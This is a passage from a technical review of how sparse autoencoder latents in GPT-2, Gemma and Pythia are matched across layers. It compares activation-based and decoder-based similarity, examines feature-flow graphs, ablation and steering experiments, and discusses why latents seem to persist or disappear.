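Two latents can be close by this measure without ever firing on the same token, if the model's activations on their tokens are similar. However, the measure still cannot distinguish the latents in the perpendicular pair. They fire with equal strength on the same tokens, so their clouds are identical and the distance is zero.

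#### Accuracy across layers

Cao and colleagues compared their method with three others: decoder cosine, a version of SAE Match, and attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much an earlier latent contributes to a later one. They sampled 100 latents for each pair of layers. A language model wrote a caption for each latent from its most strongly activating text, then judged whether the captions of matched latents were similar. The table gives the percentage judged similar, averaged over five runs of the judge.

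| Model and layers | Activation clouds | Decoder cosine | SAE Match | Attribution patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68.2 | 66.2 | 55.6 | 8.6 |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 23.2 | 20.0 | 22.2 | 10.6 |
| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 17.2 | 12.4 | 10.0 | 6.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 13 | 58.6 | 20.4 | 17.2 | 27.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 25 | 33.6 | 10.0 | 6.6 | 13.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 0 and 25 | 34.8 | 8.4 | 8.0 | 11.6 |

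For the distant layers, composing decoder matches one layer at a time reduced accuracy to between 5% and 8% in GPT-2. In Gemma, it gave 4% to 11%, with a small improvement only for SAE Match between layers 12 and 25.

Activation matching has a large advantage only in Gemma, where the SAEs take the output of each layer's MLP as input, while the GPT-2 SAEs take the residual stream. An MLP's output is what one layer adds, so the next layer's MLP need not write the same feature in the same direction. Decoder matching relies on the residual stream carrying content forward. In adjacent GPT-2 layers, where the SAEs can use that continuity, decoder cosine is only two points behind.

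Most of the improvement also seems to come from using activation vectors rather than from transport. Reducing each cloud to its weighted average gave 55.2% for Gemma layers 12 and 13, close to the full method's 58.6%. For layers 12 and 25, the average did better than the full method, with 39.6% against 33.6%. Using only the vector from the token with the strongest activation gave 37.6% for layers 12 and 13, still well above decoder cosine.

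The experiment is good evidence that information about when latents fire can improve on decoder directions. However, it had no activation correlation baseline, so it does not show whether clouds are better than correlating activations on the same tokens. It also excluded latents that fired fewer than 30 times in samples of 128,000 tokens for GPT-2 and 1.28 million for Gemma. Decoder matching should have its greatest advantage on these rare latents.

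#### How much the judge can settle

The judge and the winning method rely on much the same information. The method matches latents whose strongest activations occur in similar contexts, and the judge compares captions written from the text that activates each latent most strongly. Neither uses the latent's decoder direction or its effect on the output, so the judge would not distinguish latents with opposite effects if they fired on the same text.

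*Feature Lottery?* shows how large a bias this kind of overlap can produce. It measured the share of each latent's 100 strongest tokens that belonged to the same part of speech, such as nouns. A latent keeps its position in the dictionary throughout a training run, so it can be identified at any step. The correlation between a latent's share at step 46 and its share at the end of training was only 0.03. When latents were instead paired by activation similarity, the correlation was about 0.30, because this method pairs latents that fire on similar tokens, and such latents tend to favour the same parts of speech.

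The judge is noisy as well. When Cao and colleagues repeated their method on GPT-2 layers 5 and 6 with the same settings, it scored 72.2% instead of 68.2%. That difference is twice the method's original lead over decoder cosine. The reported 90% intervals of about two points include variation between runs of the judge but not variation from the choice of 100 latents.

The researchers also tested the matches more directly, by replacing latents at the later layer with their matches and measuring the model's prediction error. In Gemma layers 12 and 13, the error was 2.74784 with activation clouds and 2.74774 with decoder cosine, even though the judge had accepted nearly three times as many matches from activation clouds. The test may be too insensitive, since replacing a few latents among thousands changes little, but its result doesn't support the large difference in how many matches the judge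 accepted.

The researchers also tested the methods on latents for single-digit addition, whose activation patterns are easier to interpret. They recorded each latent's activation on the equals sign for all 100 sums from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9 and plotted the 100 values as a grid. A latent that detects 5 as the first number appears as a single bright row. Ten volunteers, who did not know which method had produced each match, compared the grids for 100 latents and strongly preferred the matches from activation clouds.

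Comparing grids tests meaning better than comparing captions, because "first number is 5" and "sum is 5" have visibly different grids but might both get the caption "addition". However, the test put decoder cosine at a disadvantage. The volunteers judged latents only by when they fired, and all the latents came from one dictionary, where training for sparsity discourages two latents from writing the same direction on the same tokens.

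### What decoder matching gets right

Activation similarity depends on the sample, so it can be high for different features that happen to occur together. If every mention of a company in the sample comes from an article about its bankruptcy, a latent for the company and one for bankruptcy could have a similarity close to 1, although their decoder directions could be different enough to distinguish them.

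More varied text helps distinguish the features by activation only if one sometimes occurs without the other. If they always occur together, as in the perpendicular pair, different decoder directions still show that an SAE writes two different vectors, but not whether the model uses them differently.

Rare latents are the other clear case for decoder matching. For a rare latent in the residual stream, a decoder cosine similarity of 0.8 with a latent in an adjacent layer is probably better evidence of a match than an activation correlation of 0.9 based on ten firings, provided the latent fired often enough in training to learn its direction.

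### Requiring both kinds of agreement

A simple way to combine the measures is to accept a match only if both similarities are high. The table shows the results of this rule for the cases above, with a threshold of 0.7 for each similarity.

| Case | Activation similarity | Decoder cosine | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction, different tokens | 0 | 1 | No |
| Same tokens, perpendicular directions | 1 | 0 | No |
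| Opposite directions, different tokens | 0 | −1 | No |
| Parent and one of four equal children | 0.5 | 1 | No |
| Same feature in a new direction at the next layer | High | Low | No |
| Nearly parallel directions, opposite effects | High | 0.98 | Yes |

The first three rejections are correct. Requiring both activation and decoder similarity would also remove most accidental matches between rare latents, since two unrelated latents that share a few tokens are unlikely to share a direction too. It would not remove pairs that fire on the same tokens and write nearly the same direction but have opposite effects, and finding those requires ablation. It would also not remove latents that only detect a single token, because the token's embedding can persist in the residual stream and give both layers similar directions and activations.

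The formula for causal similarity suggests a single score that does the same job. If J leaves every vector unchanged, causal similarity equals activation similarity times decoder cosine. This product measures how similar the latents' contributions to the activations are in timing and direction. It is 0 for both extreme cases and 0.5 for each of the four children. Between layers, the product is only as meaningful as the decoder cosine, so a feature that changes direction will still score low.

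Requiring latents to match on both activations and decoder directions makes the accepted matches more reliable but leaves more latents unmatched. The split parent and the feature that changed direction both fail this combined test, although neither feature has disappeared. A study should therefore not count every rejected latent as lost. At a minimum, it should check whether the latent has a partner by either measure alone, and whether several latents together account for its firings.

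## Feature-flow graphs and what their edges mean

In a feature-flow graph, each node is a latent at one layer of a model, and each edge links two latents from different layers that have a high similarity score. Researchers use these graphs to follow a latent through the model and to guess which earlier latents produce it. Similarity alone can support following a latent, but the claim that one latent produces another is causal and needs interventions on the model.

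### From scores to a graph

The full graph that Balcells and colleagues built for GPT-2 small has 294,912 nodes, one for every latent in the 12 dictionaries. It has more than 6 billion edges, each a scored pair of latents in adjacent layers. Each of the four similarity measures gives a different graph on the same nodes.

A graph with every edge would be unreadable, so the researchers keep only edges above a threshold that depends on their purpose. They require a Pearson correlation of 0.95 to treat two latents as equivalent, but only 0.1 when they look for groups of related latents. The lower threshold includes pairs that are only very loosely related, such as a layer-10 latent for proper names and a layer-11 latent for cities, states and countries, which have a correlation of 0.136.

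Even a thinned graph is too large to inspect as a whole. One way to make it readable is to run a single prompt and draw only the latents active on it. The prompt determines which nodes appear, but the edge scores still come from 10 million tokens of other text. An edge therefore means that two latents usually fire together and were both active on this prompt, but it doesn't show that one affected the other on it.

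*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) computes edges by correlating latents in adjacent layers across the prompt's tokens. It drops latents that fire on more than 1% of text in general and treats each connected group of the remaining latents as a component. These edges describe the prompt itself, but a short prompt has few tokens, so more of the correlations will be accidental. Interventions on the components showed that only a few had a significant causal effect for most of the relations tested.

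### Communities of latents

Balcells and colleagues also searched the full graph for communities, meaning groups of latents with more or stronger edges among themselves than to the rest. They used two general-purpose algorithms, Louvain and Leiden. Both can maximise modularity, which is the share of edge weight inside communities minus the share expected if edges joined nodes at random. Louvain starts with every node in its own community and moves nodes between communities as long as modularity rises. It then treats each community as a single node and repeats these moves. Leiden adds a step that prevents poorly connected communities.

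The simplest communities are chains of latents, one per layer, that share many of their most strongly activating tokens. Others have several latents at each layer. One community of 11 latents concerns C++. In three communities the researchers detail, latents at the same layer had cosine similarities of at least 0.75, although the algorithm grouped them using only activation scores. This agreement is some evidence that the groups are real, but the researchers chose which examples to present.

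Communities can also combine concepts that a reader would keep apart. One community of 24 latents, found with Louvain on Pearson correlations above 0.1, covers both the names "Allen" and "Adams". Different measures, thresholds and algorithms give different partitions. Ordinary modularity fits a layered graph poorly because its random baseline allows edges between any two latents, but in this graph only latents in adjacent layers can be connected. Balcells and colleagues suggest penalising communities that contain many latents from the same layer.

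### The panic chain

The panic latent, which the researchers found through its community, is the clearest case of a latent that persists across several layers. The correlations between successive latents from layer 0 to layer 5 are 0.97, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.98. The layer-5 latent also correlates at 0.96 with a latent at layer 6, so the chain probably continues.

Each score compares only adjacent layers, but together the scores limit how much the latents at the two ends of the chain can differ. A Pearson correlation is the cosine of the angle between two lists of activations after subtracting their averages. Correlations of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 correspond to angles of about 14, 11 and 8 degrees. The angle between the ends is at most the sum of the angles along the chain, about 50 degrees, so the latents at layers 0 and 5 have a correlation of at least 0.64. If the small discrepancies at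 each step were unrelated, the correlation would be close to the product of the five scores, or 0.92.

Chains of weaker correlations do not guarantee that their ends are positively correlated. A correlation of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees, so three such links can add up to more than 90 degrees, and the ends can be uncorrelated or negatively correlated. A long path through a graph with a correlation threshold of 0.1 therefore shows very little about whether its ends are related.

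Strong edges also help catch wrong labels. A layer-3 latent was labeled "names followed by a country or position", but it has a correlation of 0.9976 with a layer-4 latent for the string "aur". Balcells and colleagues looked at the text that activates the layer-3 latent most strongly and found that this latent, too, responds to "aur".

### General latents and specialised ones

Some communities start from a general latent and lead to narrower ones. Latent 2/24349 fires on "evidence" in court cases, discussions of the causes of economic events, and reports of scientific data. Two layers later, 4/8314 fires on evidence in court. Latent 5/16673 responds to "special" in several contexts, and 7/5871 responds to "Special" in the titles of law enforcement officials. *Analyzing how SAE features evolve across a forward pass*, the team's short summary, describes the later "evidence" latents as firing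 in mutually exclusive contexts.

The edges in both communities are based on necessity, which detects containment that Pearson correlation can miss. However, necessity is less reliable when scores are chained across several layers. Suppose a layer-3 latent fires on 1,000 tokens, a layer-2 latent fires on 900 of them, and a layer-4 latent fires only on the other 100. The necessity scores along the path are 0.9 and 1.0, but the layer-2 and layer-4 latents never fire together. Claiming that a general latent leads to a specialised one two layers later therefore requires computing the score between those two latents directly.

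Even a correct path can be interpreted in two ways. The model may distinguish legal evidence from scientific evidence only at later layers, after attention has gathered enough context. Or it may already distinguish them at layer 2, where the dictionary happens to have one broad latent instead of several narrow ones. We cannot tell from activation scores which interpretation is right, and Balcells and colleagues say they have no theory of how specialisation occurs. Training a wider dictionary at layer 2 would be an obvious check.

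### Relations that resemble AND and OR

Necessity and sufficiency can also suggest how several latents combine. Balcells and colleagues looked for latents with exactly two very strong edges from the previous layer. Their examples include the following, where every listed score is at least 0.999:

| Measure | Two earlier latents | Later latent |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Baltic places (1/9238); place names, especially Estonia (1/12192) | Estonia (2/20513) |
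| Necessity | Animals, especially sheep (1/1411); the word "Lamb" (1/13700) | Lamb (2/1218) |
| Sufficiency | Organisations with "Life" in their names (0/303); MetLife Stadium and Half-Life (0/7012) | "Life" (1/17435) |
| Sufficiency | Current status (1/1208); current states or events (1/6032) | "currently" (2/4672) |

In the Estonia example, each parent is inactive on at most 0.1% of the tokens where the later latent fires, so both parents are active together on at least 99.8% of those tokens. This looks like an AND gate, which produces an output only when both of its inputs are on.

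But an AND gate also fires whenever both inputs are on, and necessity scores don't measure this. Suppose the two parents fire together on 10,000 tokens, and the later latent fires on 500 of those and no others. Both necessity scores are 1, but the later latent fires on only 5% of the tokens where an AND gate would.

One parent may also be redundant. Suppose the Baltic latent fires on 5,000 tokens, the Estonia parent on 600 of those, and the later latent on 580 of the 600. The later latent then fires on nearly all the tokens that activate both parents, but the Estonia parent alone predicts it just as well, because the Baltic latent is always active when the Estonia parent is. The apparent gate would be one latent carried through to the later layer while a broader latent is also active. This is quite plausible given the labels, since Estonia is a Baltic country.

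A better test would compare how often the later latent fires when neither parent is active, when only one is, and when both are. An AND gate should give a high rate only when both parents are active, and an OR gate should give a low rate only when neither is. High sufficiency alone can't establish an OR gate, since the "Life" latent could also fire on many phrases that activate neither parent. The test requires counts for three latents at a time, but the graph stores scores only for pairs.

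Even a perfect table of counts would not show whether the earlier latents cause the later one to activate. All three Estonia latents might respond separately to the embedding of the token "Estonia". If the model computed an AND of the two parents, ablating either one should stop the later latent from activating.

Balcells and colleagues read the labels of groups found with each of the four measures and judged that necessity and sufficiency gave the clearest logical relations, but they didn't score this comparison. They also warn that the approximation gets worse as the number of parents grows, because the errors add up.

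### Flow graphs with MLP and attention latents

A graph of residual-stream latents can show that a latent has no predecessor, but not where in the layer it came from. Laptev and colleagues therefore added latents from SAEs trained on the outputs of each layer's attention and MLP. Their graphs for Gemma 2 2B use decoder cosines instead of activations. They start from a latent in the residual stream after a layer and find the highest cosine between its decoder direction and any latent in the residual stream before the layer, in the attention output and in the MLP output. The three scores suggest where the latent came from:

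| Best cosine with the earlier residual stream | Best cosine with MLP or attention | Suggested origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Translated: carried over from the previous layer |
| High | High | Processed: already present and modified by the layer |
| Low | High | Newborn: written by the layer |
| Low | Low | Not explained by cosine |

The thresholds for "high" and "low" vary by layer. Repeating the search backwards, one layer at a time, gives the flow graph.

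One example graph starts at layer 24 with latent 14548, which concerns particle physics and the Standard Model, and traces it back through earlier layers. The matched latents from layer 23 back to layer 8 all have descriptions concerning particle physics or closely related topics. At layer 7, the matched residual latent has a cosine of 0.82 with an MLP latent for datasets and classification, but only 0.30 with its residual predecessor, a latent for dark matter detection. Laptev and colleagues call the layer 7 latent processed because they read the MLP as adding a theme of measurement to existing physics content. Newborn would be at least as natural a label, given the residual score of 0.30. In one of their steering experiments, they cut graphs wherever this score fell below 0.5.

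The path continues back to layer 0, where the latent's description concerns neglect or care in families. This latent is probably not a precursor of the particle physics feature. Every latent has a most similar predecessor, however poor the match, so without a threshold the procedure always produces a complete path.

#### Do the suggested predecessors fire?

Laptev and colleagues checked the cosine scores against activations on 1,000 texts from four datasets, sampling five tokens from each. For every residual latent active on those tokens, they recorded which of its three matched predecessors were also active. Latents with different combinations of active predecessors had visibly different cosine scores, so the scores carry information about joint activity. For example, latents that fired with only their MLP match tended to have high MLP cosines and low residual ones.

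But they don't give a latent a fixed origin. The same latent often fell into different groups on different tokens, and the largest group overall had no active predecessor. Some of these cases may be matching errors, and others may be latents that depend on several earlier ones or on other tokens through attention. The attention results also depend on the SAEs. Attention predecessors were rare with the SAEs the researchers trained for Gemma but common with a public set for Llama, and the researchers suspect their own training was at fault.

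They then removed the matched predecessors and checked whether the later latent switched off. This test covered 13,106 active latents at layers 6, 12 and 18. Removing the match with the highest cosine worked much better than removing a random one of the top five. When a latent had active predecessors in both the residual stream and a module, switching it off usually required removing all of them.

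This is causal evidence, though part of the result follows from how the matches were chosen. A predecessor with a high cosine writes in nearly the same direction as the later latent, so removing it takes away much of what that latent detects. The fifth-best match writes in a less similar direction, so removing it should have less effect, whatever the layer computes.

### Steering with a flow graph

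If a graph connects latents for the same theme, changing all of them should control the theme better than changing one. Laptev and colleagues tested this by suppressing scientific concepts in Gemma 2 2B's answers to a prompt about the biggest problem in theoretical physics. They started with ten latents at layers 3 to 24 and used flow graphs to find related ones. GPT-4o mini rated each answer (up to 96 tokens) from 0 to 5 for coherence and for the presence of the theme. Intervening on the latents from the graphs suppressed the theme better than intervening on the original ten. Intervening at all layers up to a given one also did better than intervening at that layer alone.

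Promoting a theme had a clearer drawback, because steering at many layers, which usually strengthened the theme, could make the text less coherent. The researchers began with four latents at layer 12, for anger, mental health, weddings and religion. They extended each graph in both directions until the residual cosine fell below 0.5, and dropped MLP and attention latents with a cosine below 0.15.

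In a smaller experiment, Laptev and colleagues steered the model toward the topic of research methodology, starting from ten latents at layers 12 to 25. Single-layer steering used a strength of 8. Cumulative steering started at a strength of 3 and multiplied it by e^(−0.25) with each layer, giving about 1.1 at layer 4 and 0.15 at layer 12. The best result came from steering at layer 5, which had none of the original ten latents. They caution that they did not tune these settings properly.

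The experiments show that the graphs can find useful latents, but provide weak evidence that the edges are correct. The methods being compared also differ in how many latents they change and how strongly. A stricter control would steer with the same number of latents at the same layers, chosen by theme without using the graph.

*CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the edges themselves. The method links two latents only if they are active on the same input and have a decoder cosine above 0.10. It keeps edges that are more common on examples of a behaviour than on contrasting examples. To steer the model, it then adds the average decoder direction of the selected latents at each layer. Across four datasets and two models, it was the only one of nine methods to reduce the target behaviour by at least 0.02 in every case while keeping the text within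 the paper's fluency limits. These limits are based on comparing perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is, with and without steering.

Removing the cosine requirement had mixed effects. In Gemma 2 2B, steering against sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated view) no longer met the fluency limits, but the reduction in toxicity grew from 0.075 to 0.088. In Llama 3.1 8B, the reduction in sycophancy fell from 0.128 to 0.093. Steering Llama at only one layer reduced sycophancy by 0.193, more than the full method did, and with less loss of fluency. Saadatinia and colleagues conclude that alignment and multiple layers are both necessary, which is too strong for these results. They acknowledge that their criteria only approximate causal influence and don't establish it for any single edge.

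### Testing edges by ablation

Balcells and colleagues tested individual edges by removing the earlier latent and measuring the change in the later one. They ran a batch of text through GPT-2 small and recorded the earlier SAE's reconstruction error and the next layer's latent activations. Then they ran the same batch again, set one latent in the earlier SAE to zero, decoded the result and added the error back. If they had left the error out, the later latents could also have changed because of what the SAE failed to reconstruct. They measured the effect of the ablation as the absolute value of the average change in the later latent's activation.

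The researchers could remove only one latent at a time, so testing every edge was impractical. For each measure, they divided the scores into ten equal ranges and drew ten random latent pairs from each range for each of the 11 pairs of layers, or 1,100 latent pairs per measure. This sampled strong edges as often as weak ones, which are far more common.

The average effect rose with similarity for all four measures, though least clearly for Jaccard. The relation was weak, and the researchers conclude that their edges often point to causal relations but are primarily correlational. Some of the weakness may come from how the effect was measured. Changes are in raw activation units, so a latent with typical activations of 50 can change far more than one with activations of 2. Averaging before taking the absolute value also lets increases on some tokens cancel decreases on others.

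Redundant parents are a more basic problem. If either of two latents is enough to make a later latent fire, as in an OR gate, removing one has little effect because the other still activates it. Testing them one at a time would make both appear to have no influence. Single ablations are therefore least informative about some of the relations that the graph is meant to reveal. Removing both parents together would expose the dependence, but there are many more combinations to test.

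Removing a latent at layer 3 removes its direction from the residual stream, so a layer-4 latent that detects the same direction will usually weaken even if the layer between them did nothing relevant. The edge is then causal in that the later latent depends on the earlier content, but even a large effect is not evidence that the layer computed one latent from the other.

#### Edges from encoder and decoder weights

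Another kind of edge compares what one latent writes with what the next one reads. Its weight is the dot product of the earlier latent's decoder direction, d_i, and the later latent's encoder row, w_j:

$$M_{ji} = w_j \cdot d_i$$

If the decoder's output goes straight into the later encoder, raising latent i's activation by 1 raises latent j's value before the activation function by M_ji. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, use this score for dictionaries they train to correspond. Each layer's latents learn to predict the active latents at the next layer, which reduces the need to match them afterwards.

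This score is closer to a mechanism than decoder cosine is, but it isn't a causal effect. It leaves out the biases and TopK's limit on the number of active latents, which can keep latent j inactive despite a large positive input. Kaneko and colleagues also note that their training directly rewards correspondence between layers. High scores therefore mainly show that the training worked, and the researchers rely on steering and ablation for independent evidence.

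### Scoring two sources together

Each edge described so far connects two latents. But a later latent may depend on both the content already in the residual stream and what the MLP adds to it. Droste and colleagues therefore built a list of triples, which they call a transition atlas. Each triple consists of a state latent in the residual stream before a layer, an update latent in that layer's MLP output, and a target latent in the residual stream after the layer.

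Their main experiment covers the step from layer 7 to layer 8 of Pythia-160M. For each token, they encode the layer-8 residual stream with and without the MLP's output, which shows how much the MLP changed every target latent. They then score each triple by

$$\frac{E[z\mid s,u]-E[z\mid s]-E[z\mid u]+E[z]}{\text{std}(z)}$$

where z is the target's activation, and E[z | s, u] is its average on tokens where the state latent s and the update latent u are both active. Suppose the target averages 0.1 overall, 0.5 when the state latent is active and 0.6 when the update latent is. If their contributions simply added up, the average with both active would be 1.0 and the score would be 0. If the average were 3.0 instead and the standard deviation 1, the score would be 2. A high score therefore means that the target is more active with both latents than their separate averages would predict, as it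 would be for an AND gate.

From 20 million tokens, the researchers obtained 199 million candidate triples and filtered them to 262,735. They tested these by finding tokens where the state and update latents were both active, subtracting the update latent's contribution from the MLP output, and encoding the changed residual stream. They called an effect strong if the target's average activation changed by at least two standard deviations, and 38,125 triples (14.5%) met this threshold.

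#### What decoder cosine finds and misses

A high decoder cosine was a good sign of a strong effect. Of the 3,211 triples whose update and target latents had a cosine of at least 0.7, 70.2% had strong effects, compared with about 14% of the rest. In these high-cosine triples, the MLP probably writes the target's direction more or less directly, as in the newborn latents of Laptev and colleagues.

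However, such cases were a small minority. Both the state–target and the update–target cosine were below 0.7 in 88.0% of the triples with strong effects, and below 0.4 in 62.1%. A graph that kept only edges with high cosines would therefore have missed most of the strong effects in the atlas.

The same test in Gemma 3 4B, from layer 21 to layer 22, gave a weaker result. The researchers tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked of 231,198 triples, and 12,139 had strong effects. Both cosines were below 0.7 in 53.6% of these and below 0.4 in 18.9%. When they instead took the 30,000 triples with the highest update–target cosines, the list included 68.2% of the strong effects they had found, compared with only 13.8% for state–target cosines. Ranking by update–target cosine can therefore recover many strong effects that a fixed threshold of 0.7 would reject, at least in this model.

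#### How strong is a strong effect?

If the standard deviation covers all tokens, as the formula suggests, two standard deviations is a low threshold for latents that rarely fire. A latent that fires at strength 1 on 0.1% of tokens has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so an ablation that lowered its activation from 1 to 0.93 would count as strong. For a latent that fires at the same strength on 10% of tokens, the activation would have to fall to 0.4. A useful second measure would be the share of the target's activation that the ablation removes.

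The ablation also removes only the update latent. It shows that this latent affects the target on tokens where the state latent is active, but not that the state latent makes any difference. Showing a joint effect would require comparing the same ablation with and without the state latent. In a separate test, Droste and colleagues removed state latents, which strongly affected the update latent in 91.9% of 4,096 highly ranked pairs. This supports a chain from state to update to target, but it doesn't show that state and update latents combine in the way the interaction score suggests.

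Counting triples can also exaggerate the number of separate relations. The same update latent and target can appear with many state latents, and each combination counts as another triple even if the update latent alone produces the effect.

#### What the atlas leaves out

The percentages also depend on which triples reached the ablation stage. Droste and colleagues kept only the 64 most active latents per token during data collection. On each token, they ranked candidates by the product of the state activation, the update activation and the MLP's change to the target. Later filters removed triples that occurred too rarely. These steps could have removed strong effects among weakly active or rare latents before ablation, so 88.0% is a share of the strong effects in the atlas, not of all strong effects in the layer.

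The selection also puts state–target cosine at a disadvantage. If a latent passes through the layer without any change from the MLP, the product is zero and its triples rank last, yet decoder matching between residual streams should find such latents most easily. The atlas is good evidence that decoder cosine misses many effects of MLP updates, but it doesn't measure how well cosine matches latents that persist across the layer.

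Droste and colleagues describe the atlas as precision-oriented, meaning that it favours likely effects over complete coverage. Estimating what it misses would require ablating a random sample of the discarded triples, along with some chosen only for their high decoder cosines.

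## What it means when a latent persists or disappears across layers

A latent persists if it has a match in the next layer's dictionary and disappears if it doesn't. A latent appears if it has no match in the previous layer's dictionary. These terms describe only latents, so a latent can disappear even if the model still represents the feature it captured.

### How many latents disappear

Balcells and colleagues counted persistent, appearing and disappearing latents in GPT-2 small, requiring a Pearson correlation of at least 0.95 for a match. More than half of the latents appeared or disappeared at each layer, and the share rose to 80% in the later layers. They suggest that earlier layers may build up features that the model uses later and then drops from the residual stream.

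An experimenter chose the 0.95 correlation threshold by reading the automatically written labels of random pairs of latents and judging whether the two had the same meaning. The experimenter started with pairs correlated near 0.5, then used binary search, moving to higher or lower correlations depending on the answer, and settled at about 0.95. Pairs below that level can be closely related without being equivalent. For example, a latent labelled "long number sequences" has a correlation of 0.824 with one labelled "phone numbers".

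The labels are a weak basis for this choice because some of them are wrong. One layer-0 latent fires on "pad" and "pads" but has a label about padding and cushioning. It correlates at 0.99 with a layer-1 latent whose label describes objects with flat surfaces. An experimenter who relied on these labels would reject the pair and raise the threshold, and more latents would count as disappearing. A binary search never returns to a range it has ruled out, so a single mistake can determine the final threshold.

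At a correlation threshold of 0.95, a small change in a latent can be counted as a disappearance. Suppose a rare latent fires at constant strength, and its counterpart at the next layer fires on 90% of the same tokens and nowhere else. Their correlation is 0.949, just below the threshold, so the pair is counted as one disappearance and one appearance, although the latent has only become slightly narrower. At a threshold of 0.90, the pair would still match if the counterpart missed up to 19% of the tokens.

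Balcells and colleagues let latents share a partner, but few can at a threshold of 0.95. Two latents that both correlate at 0.95 with a third must correlate with each other at 0.805 or more, so they would be near-duplicates within one dictionary. Because few latents share a partner and the dictionaries have equal width, roughly as many latents should appear at each step as disappear.

Some latents go unmatched for reasons unrelated to differences between layers. Latents that never fire can't match anything, and many latents go unmatched even between two SAEs trained on the same layer from different seeds. The natural baseline would be the share of latents unmatched between two such SAEs at the same threshold.

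#### Turnover at different depths

How turnover changes with depth depends heavily on the measure. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the same GPT-2 small dictionaries as Balcells and colleagues, but matched latents by decoder cosine, with a much looser threshold of 0.3. The table gives the share of latents without a match at the next layer.

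| Model and requirement | Layers 0 to 1 | Layers 1 to 2 | Later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, Pearson ≥ 0.95 | Over 50% | Over 50% | Rising to 80% |
| GPT-2 small, decoder cosine ≥ 0.3 | 86.8% | 16.0% | 30–40% |
| Gemma 2 2B, decoder cosine ≥ 0.3 | 82.8% | 51.9% | Under 5% |

If the Pearson share at the first step in GPT-2 small is below its later peak of 80%, more than 20% of layer-0 latents have a partner with nearly the same activations. But only 13.2% have a partner with even a loosely similar direction, so some latents must keep their firing pattern while their direction changes almost completely.

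The rise to 80% under Pearson correlation may partly come from using the same threshold at every layer. Wang and colleagues found that latents for complex themes correlated less strongly with their counterparts than latents for individual tokens did. Of the 364 latents in GPT-2 small that met Cho and colleagues' strict definition of a single-token latent, 331 were at layer 0. If latents in later layers are more complex, fewer will reach the 0.95 threshold, even if the model drops no more features there than in earlier layers.

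There may also be a real change late in the model, with latents that describe the text giving way to latents that help predict the next token. In Gemma 2, *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that latents in the first half of the model mostly reflect the input, while those in the last third mostly promote particular outputs. But fewer than 5% of latents lose their cosine match at each later step in Gemma 2 2B, so the change there would have to be gradual.

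### Why a latent can lose its match

A latent may have no match for several reasons, and more than one can apply at once. To help tell them apart, researchers can train a linear probe, which is a linear model, to predict the latent's activations from the next layer's activation vectors.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The model dropped the feature | A probe on the next layer's vectors fails |
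| The layer rotated the feature | A probe succeeds, but along a direction far from the old one |
| The latent split | Several new latents fire almost only where the old one did, and together they cover its firings |
| The latent merged with others | One new latent fires wherever the old one did, but also on many other tokens |
| The next SAE failed to learn the feature | A probe succeeds on the next layer's vectors but fails on the SAE's reconstruction of them |
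| The threshold was too strict | The best partner falls just short of it and responds to the same text |

A latent can't disappear under activation matching just because the feature's direction rotates between layers. If the next SAE learns the rotated direction, its latent fires on the same tokens and the correlation stays high. Rotation can make a latent seem to disappear under decoder matching, or when the next SAE fails to learn the new direction.

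A successful probe shows that the information is available at the next layer, but not that the model uses it. For example, a probe for a latent that fires on "panic" could succeed simply by detecting the word.

A layer has to cancel a feature's contribution to the residual stream to remove it, so erasing most features at every layer would require a lot of cancellation. It would also be hard to reconcile with Lawson and colleagues' finding that activation vectors at adjacent layers are fairly similar, and more so in larger models. However, the share of latents that disappear counts rare and common ones equally, so a high share doesn't necessarily mean that the stream's content has changed much.

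The next SAE can plausibly fail to recover a feature that is still present. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows mathematically that SAEs generally don't recover the true features exactly. They shrink features that overlap with others, and more overlap causes more shrinkage. In one example, two features with true values of 1.0 and 0.8 come out as 0.2 and 0. A feature could therefore pass through a layer unchanged but vanish from the next dictionary because it overlaps with more features there.

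The best way to divide features among latents may also change with depth. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives conditions that pairs of latents in an optimal dictionary should meet. When an SAE trained on layer 8 was applied to other layers, the number of pairs that broke these conditions grew with distance from layer 8. SAEs trained separately on each layer may therefore divide features among their latents differently, even if the model keeps every feature.

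A small reorganisation of latents can bring a match below the threshold. In the earlier absorption example, based on the model of Suvorikova and colleagues, the general latent has a similarity of 0.89 with its remaining counterpart. With a threshold of 0.95, it would count as having disappeared, as would a latent that splits into four equal parts.

### Looking for lost latents in the reconstruction error

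Balcells and colleagues tested whether disappearing latents were still in the next layer's residual stream but missing from that layer's dictionary. If so, the next SAE's reconstruction error should contain the latents' contributions.

The researchers ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 small and selected the tokens on which a latent reached at least 10% of its maximum activation. For each one, they passed the next layer's activation vector x′ through that layer's SAE and subtracted the reconstruction x̂′. They then projected the error onto the old latent's decoder direction d:

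$$p = (x' - \hat{x}')\cdot d$$

Finally, they plotted p against the old latent's activation. If the next SAE had simply missed the feature, p should have risen with the activation. They saw no sign of this and concluded that the features no longer exist at the next layer, possibly because they split or merged.

The result counts against one explanation, that the feature kept its direction and the SAE left it out. But several other explanations also predict a projection near zero. Suppose the old latent has an activation of 10, its direction has length 1, and the rest of the error has no component along d:

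| At the next layer | Expected p |
|---|---|
| The feature keeps its direction, and the SAE misses it | 10 |
| The model has dropped the feature | 0 |
| The layer has rotated the feature by 90 degrees, and the SAE misses it | 0 |
| The feature keeps its direction, and several new latents reconstruct it | 0 |

Smaller rotations multiply the signal by the cosine of the angle. A turn of 60 degrees, for example, would halve p to 5. The cosine results suggest that directions often change substantially between layers 0 and 1, so the test is probably least informative there.

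If several new latents together reconstruct the feature, the reconstruction error won't contain it. The feature is still in the residual stream and the new dictionary represents it, but no single latent corresponds to the old one. Searching the error therefore can't distinguish a feature that is no longer in the residual stream from one that the new dictionary represents with several latents.

#### Which latents the test covered

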